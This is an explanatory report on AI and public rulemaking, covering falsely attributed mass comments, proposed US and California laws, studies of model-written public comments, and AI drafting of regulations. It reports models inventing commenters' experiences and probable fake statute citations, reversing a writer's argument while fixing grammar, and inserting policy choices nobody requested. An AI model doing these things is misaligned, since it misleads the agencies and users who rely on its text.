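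Email confirmation does more to protect people from having their names used without permission. The agency sends a link to the address on the comment and marks the comment as confirmed once someone clicks the link. If a campaign has used a real person's address, that person gets the message and can object. A forger can get around this by creating new addresses, so confirmation shows only that the sender controls an inbox. Confirming takes honest commenters little effort, but some have no email or will miss the message. The agency also has to keep their addresses.

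An agency can also contact a sample of the people named and ask whether they sent the comment. This is the most direct test of false attribution, and it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the text. If 5% of the names on a docket were false, 60 answers from a random sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one false name. Few people may reply at first, as the South Coast district found, so an agency has to budget for follow-up calls. A sample lets the agency estimate how common false attribution is, but not identify forged comments outside the sample. A call from the agency may also unsettle someone who has just criticised it.

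Verified accounts, where people prove their identity before commenting, would make stolen names much harder to use, but they would also exclude the most people. Regulations.gov lets people comment anonymously, and someone who describes safety violations at work or comments on immigration enforcement may have good reason to do so. Others have no suitable documents, or will not go through an identity check to send a short comment about a local rule. The agency would also hold a list of who said what about the government, and that list could leak.

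As a compromise, Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley and runs a community engagement company, suggested in an interview with Planning Magazine verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. The public would not see their names, though whoever verified them might. Kelly Hickler, a planner, preferred to ask for something small, such as a ZIP code. Honest commenters can easily provide one, but so can forgers, because anyone can look one up. Hickler also pointed out that online comments opened the process to people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities, who would be among the first to lose out if commenting became harder.

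### What officials have done

In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. ACUS encouraged agencies to use software to process these comments efficiently, and to keep the process transparent to the public. It also said agencies should let people request that comments falsely submitted in their names be anonymised or removed. This is sensible and cheap, but it only helps people who happen to look for comments in their names.

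The recommendation is not binding, and it came before ChatGPT. ACUS advertised for a consultant on processing public comments in April 2026, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it published a request for information on how agencies process comments. Marcum and Paine hoped their figures on docket sizes would inform that request.

In a 2024 statement, the White House promised checks beyond reCAPTCHA when people submit comments. For false attribution, it promised only that agencies would keep monitoring the problem and that an informal working group would share advice, neither of which tells people that someone has used their name.

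Congress has twice considered a law on such comments. The first bill, H.R. 7528, had some support from both parties. The House Oversight Committee's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that the committee's Democrats were divided. Jamie Raskin, their senior member, voted in favour, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was among those against. According to FastDemocracy, the House passed the bill by voice vote in May 2024 and a Senate committee approved an amended version that November. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

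Its successor, H.R. 9643, has the same title, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, and much of the same text. Agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, label mass comments, and publish a policy on how they handle mass and computer-generated comments. The GAO would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how common they will be five years later.

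The two parties' positions have hardened since 2024. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let an agency post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies, as H.R. 7528 would have. The chairman's rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), dropped that option. The sponsor, Clay Higgins, said that changes to the bill addressed the Democrats' concerns, but the committee approved it 24 to 19 on 22 July 2026, with every Democrat voting against it and every Republican who voted supporting it, as Legis1 reported. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no later step as of August. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

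The bill does not require agencies to check names, even though Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the work began, before AI, with identical comments from "false profiles". A person could submit a hundred comments under a hundred stolen names and still meet the bill's requirement that a human being submit each one. The definition of a computer-generated comment is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether the comment's "substance" comes primarily from software, and a detector can only examine the wording. A detector would flag the nurse's letter even though it would fall outside the definition.

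California's SB 1159 deals with false attribution more directly. It passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person submitted something to a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under several of the state's open-government laws. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

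This separates AI help from fraud, which the federal bill does not do. But the ban covers only fraud that uses AI. The firms that copied names into the net neutrality docket did not need a language model, so a similar campaign in California would have to be prosecuted under other laws. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that another state law requires AI companies to provide. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), those tools cover audio, images and video, so they would not help with written comments. The committee also noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, and found it "not entirely clear" what effect the bill's provision on that would have.

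### The case for leaving the channel open

Some people think agencies should accept every comment and judge only the arguments. Federal law largely supports this view, since agencies must weigh arguments but need not count commenters. If a model finds a real mistake in a cost estimate, the estimate is wrong whoever sent the comment. An agency that filtered out the comment could miss the mistake and then lose in court.

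Filtering also gives officials a way to ignore critics. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed SB 1159, warned the Assembly committee that an agency could declare someone an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Oakland Privacy, another opponent, argued that officials could not accurately tell human comments from machine-written ones without invading people's privacy, and pointed out that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias. Participants in a discussion reported in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* noted that Regulations.gov had not yet seen anything close to the scale of the 2017 flood of net neutrality comments.

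The main reply is that officials' attention is limited. An agency may be able to judge 30,000 arguments on their merits, but reading repeats leaves it less time for the others. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, similarly argues that the effort of writing to the government used to give officials a rough idea of how much people cared. If AI removes that effort, officials lose this information even when nobody commits fraud. However, the effort also kept out people who cared a great deal but lacked time or skill, and any check that restores it will keep some of them out again.

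A better reply is that many comments offer evidence as well as arguments. If a shopkeeper writes that a third of the yogurt spoils before anyone buys it, the comment is evidence because a shopkeeper wrote it. If the shopkeeper is invented, the comment is worthless as evidence, however well it reads. The number of people on each side is also worthless as evidence if the names are false.

Agencies could therefore keep accepting all comments and check senders' identities only when they plan to rely on them. They would read every argument regardless of who or what wrote it, but would confirm a personal account before basing a decision on it and contact a sample of senders before citing the size of the opposition. For instance, before the Department of Agriculture cited the opposition to its 2019 definition of "variety", it could have asked a few hundred of the listed commenters whether they had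 written the comments.

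## Whose views do AI comment-writing tools express?

Companies can pay for the time and skill that a useful comment takes, but most individuals cannot. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* analysed all 52,715 comments on five federal climate and energy rules and found a wide gap between experienced "repeat players" and individuals. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a similar gap in what people write. Individuals tend to send mass comments that contain little new information or detail about their own circumstances.

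The Brookings essay suggested asking ChatGPT for a comment supporting a proposed rule on fireworks, and improving the request by adding a reason, such as the effect of fireworks on small children and pets. It also reported that ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs objecting to a Labor Department proposal and easily turned them into a supportive comment. If users give only their position, the model has to supply the reasons, which may not be the users' own.

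### An experiment with assisted comments

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, one group with a language model and a control group without one. People at all levels of education said the model made writing easier. Reviewers rated the assisted comments higher, regardless of the writer's education.

The model did not improve people's self-reported understanding of the policy. Arsenault and Kreps note in their summary of the experiment that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. The model raised the rated quality of comments from every educational group, but no group gained more than the others, so the gap between them did not close. Arsenault and Kreps think the improvement may still matter most to less-educated people, whose comments might now be good enough for officials to take seriously.

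That is plausible, but the experiment measured reviewers' ratings, not what an agency did with the comments. A polished comment may still give the agency no reason to change anything. The result on understanding is more worrying, because people who don't understand a proposal will struggle to tell whether the model has picked the right provision or made an argument that applies to them, and are likely to accept whatever it chooses.

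### What models write without a user's view

Spangher and colleagues built DOCKETBench to find out what models choose. It draws on 558 federal dockets, which contain 22,837 proposed provisions and 43,371 distinct claims by real commenters. A claim is a single point, for example that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers.

For each docket, the researchers gave a model the proposed provisions and had it list claims, each tied to one provision. Software then found up to three real claims from the same docket that were closest in meaning to each of the model's. GPT-4o mini labelled every pair as the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing point, and only "same" counted as a match.

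Two scores summarise the matches. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match at least one human claim, and recall is the share of human claims that match at least one of the model's. Suppose commenters made 20 claims and a model wrote 10. If two of the model's claims matched five human claims, its precision would be 2/10, or 20%, and its recall 5/20, or 25%. The researchers calculated both scores for each docket and then averaged them.

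They scored writing style in a similar way, using full comments that the models wrote separately. Style here means features such as citing market trends or attaching documents.

| Model | Precision on claims | Recall on claims | Precision on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 68.8% |
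| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | 68.5% |

The models were much better at sounding like commenters than at making the same points. GPT-5 came closest on style and had the lowest precision on claims. Part of the difference comes from how style and claims were measured. Many commenters cite market trends, so that style feature is easy to match, while a claim matches only if it makes the same specific point. The software also compared each style feature with every group of similar features in the docket, but each claim with only three others.

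The limit of three matches per claim also caps recall in large dockets. GPT-5 mini wrote about 47 claims per docket, which could match at most 141 human claims. In a docket with 1,000 human claims, its recall could not exceed about 14%, however good its claims were. The results also lack a precision score for human commenters, so we can't tell how far the models fall below a typical person.

Spangher and colleagues describe the task as asking how a rule should change, but the model that produced the claims was instructed to predict what comments the public was likely to submit, considering industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. The scores therefore measure how well models guess what people will say. They are still relevant to writing tools, because a tool that fills in reasons its user did not give is also guessing what that user would say.

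Most of the models' claims (55% to 63%) made points that no commenter had made, on topics that commenters had raised. Some of these could be good points. The models also addressed 78% to 99% of the provisions in a docket, while human commenters addressed 46%, so a model might draw attention to a provision that the commenters had missed. But somebody has to decide whether a new point is true and whether they care about it.

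The models also predicted far less outright opposition than people expressed. Only 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed the proposal, compared with 30.4% of human claims, while 85.9% asked for a modification, compared with 43.8%. About 60% of its claims were procedural, such as complaints that a provision was unclear, compared with 16% of human claims. Fewer of its claims appealed to values (4.5%, compared with 26.6%) or personal experience (0.8%, compared with 5.8%). A shopkeeper who wanted the dairy requirement abolished but used a model to write the comment could end up asking for clearer guidance instead.

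### Whose side the claims take

Spangher and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with different groups of commenters. They took the pairs in which a model and a person addressed the same point, and calculated the percentage in which both took the same side (labeled "same" rather than "opposing").

Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, which include state and local agencies, and four agreed least with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed most with industry (68%) and least with unions (61%).

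This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the models were predicting what various groups would say. A model can predict that industry will object to a safety rule without favoring industry. Of the human claims that a model's claims agreed with or opposed, 18% had both an agreeing and an opposing claim from the same model.

Unions' positions are also unpopular with other commenters. The paper's main text says that models agree with unions even less than other commenters do, but its appendix concludes that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The appendix is more convincing. When the researchers compared union claims with human claims from other dockets of the same agency, the two agreed only 14% of the time, against 23% to 36% for other groups. The most direct comparison, between commenters in the same docket, had only six pairs involving unions,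 which is too few to settle the question.

The models missed most of the claims from every group, at roughly the same rate, so they did not ignore unions' claims in particular. After adjusting for which groups commented in which dockets, the researchers found that each group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what chance would produce.

Subject matter explains about half of the gap between the models' agreement with unions and their agreement with other groups. Three-quarters of unions' claims concern safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models tended to disagree with safety claims regardless of who made them.

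GPT-4o mini assigned the labels, and some are doubtful. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with the model on 86.5%. But when four other models reviewed a larger sample, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of its "opposing" labels and mostly called those pairs "related" instead. Two other judges, both openly available models, also found that agreement was lowest with unions, but they ranked the tested models differently. The pattern across groups is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages or the comparison between models.

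### What a persona changes

An obvious remedy is to tell the model on whose behalf it is writing. The researchers repeated the test with seven descriptions of the commenter, called personas, including a union concerned about worker safety and an ordinary person writing from experience, and then pooled the results.

Recall rose by 12 to 27 points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims in total. Precision changed by at most 2.2 points. A model with a union persona was hardly more likely to reproduce unions' claims than other groups' claims, but the persona did change which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with union commenters 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% of the time when it wrote as an individual.

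Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other dockets improved its precision more than giving it a persona did. Precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7% with the facts, compared with 20.3% with the personas. This makes sense because a label like "union" doesn't include specific facts, such as which machine injured someone last year.

A model can also invent the missing information. Spangher and colleagues asked models to write full comments on a renewable fuel rule as a real member of the public would. GPT-5 wrote as the owner of a small Midwestern business with a delivery fleet. The provisions it received also covered credit union advertising, so it made the imaginary owner a long-time credit union member. GPT-5 mini, writing as an individual, described friends and cousins who had taken second jobs or left town. The models may have invented these details because the instructions asked for experience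 without supplying any, but a careless user of a writing tool might give similar instructions.

Legal citations raise a similar problem. When the researchers told a model to ground its claims in law, the share of its comments that cited a statute rose from 1.0% to 85.8%, compared with 15.9% of real comments. The researchers think these citations were probably invented. The people with the most to gain from such a tool are the least able to check them, as a lawyer would.

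All five models are well behind today's best, and the researchers ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Newer models may predict comments better and invent fewer citations. However, GPT-5 was no more precise than the much weaker GPT-4o mini, and no model has access to details such as a shop's yogurt spoiling unless somebody provides them.

### When the writer's own view comes first

Most people who use a writing tool already have an opinion. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this situation. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the rating,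 the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred the model's version said it reflected their opinion better. This is a serious argument for these tools, because people may recognise their view in words they could not have come up with themselves.

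However, about 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, got a different impression of the writers. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. These writers also seemed more hopeful, less angry, better educated and richer. If someone comments on food assistance because they are short of money, using AI could therefore make their hardship less apparent.

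The more of their own writing people supplied, the less the model changed the impression they made. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only the rating and 10.2 when it received the list of reasons. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model improved a full paragraph and to 4.8 when it rewrote one. A tool that asks for a few sentences in the user's own words should therefore distort that impression less than one that asks only for a position, though it would be harder to use for people who struggle with writing.

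Röttger and colleagues had less success in correcting the problem afterwards. Warning people that AI might make them seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve their position did not make the paragraphs less extreme. A system that generated several drafts and picked the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut the added extremity by about half. But it also reduced the share of cases in which people preferred the AI version from 58.9% to 48.8%, so companies that sell writing tools may not want to use it.

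Other experiments found that AI pulls writers towards the middle. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. This result may also differ from the earlier one because a model can exaggerate a position the writer has stated, but tends to hedge when it has to infer the position.

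Even a grammar correction by an AI model can change the writer's argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student thought America might not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion. An official who read that sentence in a comment on a regulation could fairly dismiss it as confused.

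### Do assisted comments grow alike?

In the same experiment, the models' edits moved different essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that readers' impressions varied less between AI-assisted writers on 22 of 29 measures. The variation fell partly because the models changed weak writing more than strong writing.

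AI models can converge in their arguments as well as their style. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments did not substantially overlap with any other writer's, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and the others wrote about topics such as religious ritual and the history of advertising.

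The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for public comments. The newspaper invited its writers, presumably to get a range of views, whereas thousands of people affected by one rule may have the same complaint. The researchers also took one representative argument from each model, which removes some of the variation in its answers. When they asked for variety, the models produced many more distinct arguments, but a typical model still made only about half of the arguments the human writers had made.

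In a further test, more relevant to comment-writing tools, Kim and colleagues gave the models a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. This only partly restored the variety in the supporting reasons. Without such guidance, 9.1% of the models' supporting reasons were unique among essays with the same main argument, compared with 41.0% of people's. The models tended to repeat general, hedged reasons, while people gave concrete ones.

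The evidence on whether AI causes a loss of content is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts which found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. It also cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a model produced a less varied set of arguments. None of these studies used comments on regulations, so we can't infer from them how much variety a docket would lose.

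If the same thing happens there, the comments agencies receive would still be worded differently enough that software that looks for copies would miss them, as the tax officials found with the comments on digital assets, but the reasons they give would become more alike. A thousand shopkeepers with different problems might all ask for "greater flexibility", and the department would not learn which foods spoil or which suppliers refuse small orders.

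The timing of the help may matter too. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,291 sessions in which a model suggested text while people wrote about social media. Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they thought. Topics in the suggestions tended to turn up in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. In interviews, 19 writers said they felt in control and had not noticed the influence. The researchers had deliberately given this older model a strong opinion, so an ordinary tool would probably influence people less, though it would still suggest particular content.

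A comment-writing tool could avoid much of this by asking questions before it suggests any text. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer an AI dialogue that connects a person's concerns to the relevant parts of a rule. The tool might first ask a shopkeeper what sells, what spoils and what the supplier will deliver. It could then find the dairy provision, explain it, and draft a comment from the answers, leaving blanks for any figures the shopkeeper had not given.

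## How well does AI draft bills and regulations?

If a model adds reasons to a public comment that the commenter does not hold, the agency can still reject them, but anything a model adds to a draft law can become binding. Legislators have already enacted short texts that ChatGPT wrote. Officials claim that models can draft whole regulations in minutes, but they have published very little evidence of how good the drafts are.

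### Bills and ordinances

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used a 49-word prompt to ask ChatGPT for an ordinance that would stop the city's water department from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the result without telling the other councillors that ChatGPT had written it. They passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed its origin only after it took effect that November. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

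According to Rosário, ChatGPT's draft contained two provisions that the request had not mentioned. It gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter, and it excused the owner from paying water bills if the city missed the deadline. Both would cost the city money. Rosário noticed and liked them, but a busier sponsor might have submitted the draft without reading them.

American legislators began using ChatGPT in the same year. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, introduced a bill to regulate systems like ChatGPT whose title began "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT". It did not become law. In 2024, Arizona enacted a law on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) that was partly written by ChatGPT. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, had struggled with the technical definition and asked ChatGPT to write it. He later said the definition was one of the least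 amended parts of the bill. That may be because it was good or because other legislators felt unable to judge it.

The United Arab Emirates announced a much bigger plan in April 2025. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would connect the country's laws to court rulings and public services, and AI would track the effects of the laws and suggest changes. The government forecast that lawmaking would become up to 70% faster, a figure that does not measure the quality of the laws.

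Parliaments have mostly adopted tools for narrower jobs. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three in 2025, including one that helps members write amendments. The European Commission's drafting editor, LEOS, keeps a document's structure and numbering in order. The US House of Representatives has software that shows how a bill would change the wording of existing law. With such tools, the people who instruct the drafters still decide the policy, and users can check the output against a text they already have.

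### The Transportation Department's 20-minute draft

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reconstructed the event from records and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people would have to obey. A fuller prompt would probably have produced that text, but if it was missing, the demonstration could not have shown that Gemini drafts regulations well.

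The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to one attendee. Nobody reported how the department arrived at this figure, or whether it referred to words, hours or decisions. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes. He said getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. The aim was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

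The officials' main argument was speed. Complex rules can take years, and a rule that would prevent pipeline explosions can't do so until it is in force. The department also has fewer people to write rules, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. The presenter added that most of a rule's preamble, the long explanation before the binding text, was "word salad" anyway.

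Staff replied that the work requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Horton had left before the plan existed, and current models know far more law than an intern. But their drafts still need supervision, as an intern's would, and if the department has fewer experts, fewer people can find the mistakes in a 20-minute draft.

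The remark about word salad is harder to defend. An agency uses the preamble to explain its choices and answer objections, and courts read it to see whether the agency's decisions were reasoned. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that judges often check these explanations for factual and logical errors. An agency that treats the preamble as filler is likely to check it badly.

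According to one employee, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it in January 2026. It is hard to tell whether the rule has been published since, because agencies do not normally say in the Federal Register what software they used to draft a rule. In August 2026, Lee found in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking mainly to manage public comments.

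### A tool for deleting regulations

Another federal project used a model to choose which regulations to remove. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had championed, circulated a plan to eliminate about half of all federal regulations. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's account of the presentation, which estimated that roughly 100,000 rules should be trimmed and that an AI tool would do most of the work, with some feedback from staff.

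The tool, SweetREX, was named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year university student. Sweet told colleagues that it ran mainly on Gemini, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) later had to release its records on the tool. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains the instructions to staff and shows how the process worked.

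The software fed the model one section of a regulation at a time, with the statutes the regulation cited as its authority and more than 8,000 words of prompts. The model recommended keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. Staff saw the recommendations in a spreadsheet with one row per section and marked each "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". The software then used the finished spreadsheet to produce a marked-up regulation and a draft of the proposed rule, which lawyers would edit. In later stages, it would group the public's comments and draft the final rule.

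The spreadsheet's main question was whether a statute required the section. This test is hard to meet because Congress often tells an agency to set suitable standards without specifying them. The agency must then have some standard, but no particular one is strictly required. The prompts also contained nine criteria that mixed law with policy, including whether the regulation lacked a basis in the best reading of the statute and whether its costs appeared to outweigh its public benefits. HUD's description of what the model received lists statutes but no evidence about costs or benefits, so the model would have had to weigh those using general knowledge or guess.

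The instructions also favoured deletion. Staff were to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". To keep a section against the model's recommendation, they had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, but they needed only one sentence to delete a section the model had recommended keeping. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, concludes that the recommendations were "treated as presumptively correct".

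A government may legitimately want fewer regulations and ask its staff to justify each one. According to HUD's records, staff also controlled every decision. But DOGE claimed that the department had decided on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. At that pace, the extra writing needed to keep a section could easily affect how many were kept.

The tool's effect on regulations is unclear. The same presentation claimed that it had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), but did not say which ones. A person familiar with the HUD records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the Federal Register showed whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). HUD did not answer questions about the tool and does not list it in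 its public inventory of AI uses.

According to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a similar tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. The department published an inventory of its AI uses in January 2026, which the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* welcomed as a step towards transparency. But an inventory entry doesn't show which rules a tool helped write or how much of its draft was kept.

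### How a draft goes wrong

Some errors are easy to recognise if someone checks, such as when a model cites a case, statute or study that does not exist. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used generative AI to draft a policy on phones in schools, and the Alaska Beacon found that four of the draft's six citations were to nonexistent studies. The commissioner said this was an early draft and that staff had corrected it, but some of the errors were still in the version the state board of education voted on.

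Other errors lie in the connections between provisions. A clause may refer to the wrong section, or to one that another part of the same bill repeals. Deletions often create this problem. In one example from HUD's instructions, if the agency deletes a section that defines the role of a "Director", any other section that gives the Director a power has to name someone else. Another example is a phrase such as "as detailed in section 110.8" that remains after section 110.8 is deleted. A tool that examines one section at a time can easily miss such links.

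Defined terms cause trouble because a statute may give an ordinary word a special meaning. If a law defines "shop" to include market stalls, every clause about shops applies to stalls too. A model that uses the ordinary sense in a later clause changes who must obey that clause, even though each sentence reads well. The choice between "shall" and "may" matters as much. "The agency shall grant a licence" normally gives a qualified applicant a right to one, while "the agency may grant a licence" normally lets the agency refuse.

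People make all these mistakes too. When Congress rewrote the tax code in 2017, it meant to let shops and restaurants write off the cost of interior improvements quickly. The drafters left out the necessary words, so owners had to spread the cost over 39 years until Congress corrected the law in 2020. A fair test of a model would compare its errors with those of professional drafters working to the same deadline.

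The hardest faults to find are policy choices that the instructions left open and the model filled in. A human drafter who doesn't know how long a deadline should be will usually ask. A model can also ask if its users tell it to, but a request for a finished draft makes it more likely to insert a plausible number. The error is then hard to spot because a phrase like "within 14 days" is normal legal wording.

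### One clause from instruction to text

Suppose a country licenses shops to accept food vouchers and requires them to stock certain staples. The minister gives this instruction: "If a supplier lets a small shop down, give the shop a fair chance to restock before it loses its licence." A model might produce the following clause.

> (1) A small retailer that does not hold the stock required by section 8 because of a supply disruption may be given 14 days to restock.
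>
> (2) The retailer shall notify the Department within 24 hours of the disruption.
>
> (3) Subsection (1) does not apply to a retailer that has breached this Act in the past 12 months.

The clause is short and sounds professional, but it makes at least seven choices the minister did not make and contains a clear mistake. In the existing Act, section 2 defines "retailer" as a company, however many shops it owns. Section 8 covers opening hours, and section 9 covers stock.

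| Words in the draft | Choice or error | The minister's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "small" | The draft sets no limit on size | Under 200 square metres of sales floor |
| "retailer" | Subsection (1) seems to mean one shop, but under section 2 the word means the whole company | Treat each shop separately |
| "section 8" | Wrong section | Section 9 |
| "a supply disruption" | Could cover a broken fridge or an order the owner forgot to place | Only goods that the shop ordered and the supplier did not deliver |
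| "may be given" | Makes the extra time optional and does not identify who grants it | The Department must allow it |
| "14 days" | Sets a length but no starting point | 21 days from the day the delivery was due |
| "within 24 hours" | Creates a new duty to report | Remove it |
| Subsection (3) | Excludes some shops because of earlier breaches | Remove it |

A corrected version might read as follows.

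> (1) This section applies if a shop with less than 200 square metres of sales floor falls below the minimum stock in section 9 because a supplier did not deliver goods that the shop had ordered.
>
> (2) The Department must not withdraw the shop's licence because of that shortage until 21 days after the day on which the delivery was due.

Most of the work went into questions that only the minister could answer. Some of the model's suggestions were reasonable, and another minister might have kept the duty to report. The suggestions become a problem when nobody decides whether to keep them. A shopkeeper who reported a missed delivery after two days could then lose a licence because of a deadline that no elected official had considered.

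The corrected clause still doesn't settle whether each missed delivery starts a new 21-day period. If it does, and the supplier misses a delivery every fortnight, the shop might never have to restock. Testing the clause on an example would reveal this problem, which someone rereading it might miss.

### What tests of drafting have measured

Published tests cover parts of drafting bills and regulations better than the whole task. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reviews the evidence that models can pass law school and bar exams. It says specially trained models can produce impressive documents, especially in private law, which includes contracts, but concludes that commercial models are limited at drafting law. Contracts are a better fit for models because there are many similar ones to imitate, the parties can clarify their wishes, and a badly written term usually binds only those who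 signed. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) proposes evaluating generated legal clauses by the risk they create. That would suit statutes too, since a clear sentence that removes somebody's rights matters more than clumsy wording.

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduced LaborBench, a test closer to legislation. Some American states want to use AI to shorten their legal codes, and one has claimed to cut a third of its code this way. To do this safely, a model must first be able to determine what the existing law provides. Each year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling tables of how unemployment insurance law differs between states on 101 points. LaborBench turns those tables into questions with known answers. To answer them, models have to find the relevant statute in a large collection of state law and read it correctly. The models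 were helpful for preliminary research, but they were far too inaccurate to simplify a code without close supervision.

LaborBench tests how well a model understands existing law, not how well it drafts. The result still matters for tools like SweetREX, because a model that misreads a statute will also be wrong about which regulations the statute requires. The models tested are now well over a year old. Newer ones would probably score higher, but they would have to be tested on the same questions to show by how much.

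The closest test of how well AI finds errors in legislation also uses contracts. CLAUSE, a 2025 benchmark, contains more than 7,500 real contracts altered to include ten kinds of flaw. Leading models often missed the subtle flaws and had even more trouble explaining why a flaw mattered legally. Errors in statutes may be harder to find when the conflicting provision is in another law that the model wasn't given, but the consistent numbering of official codes makes references easier to trace.

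A good test of legislative drafting would use real instructions that legislators gave to professional drafters. Models and drafters would each write a clause from the same instructions, and experienced drafters would review the clauses without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers would count wrong references, misused terms, and choices that the instructions did not support. They would also count how many of those choices the writer had pointed out. This last count matters most, because a model that writes "I have assumed 14 days; please confirm" lets the legislator decide.

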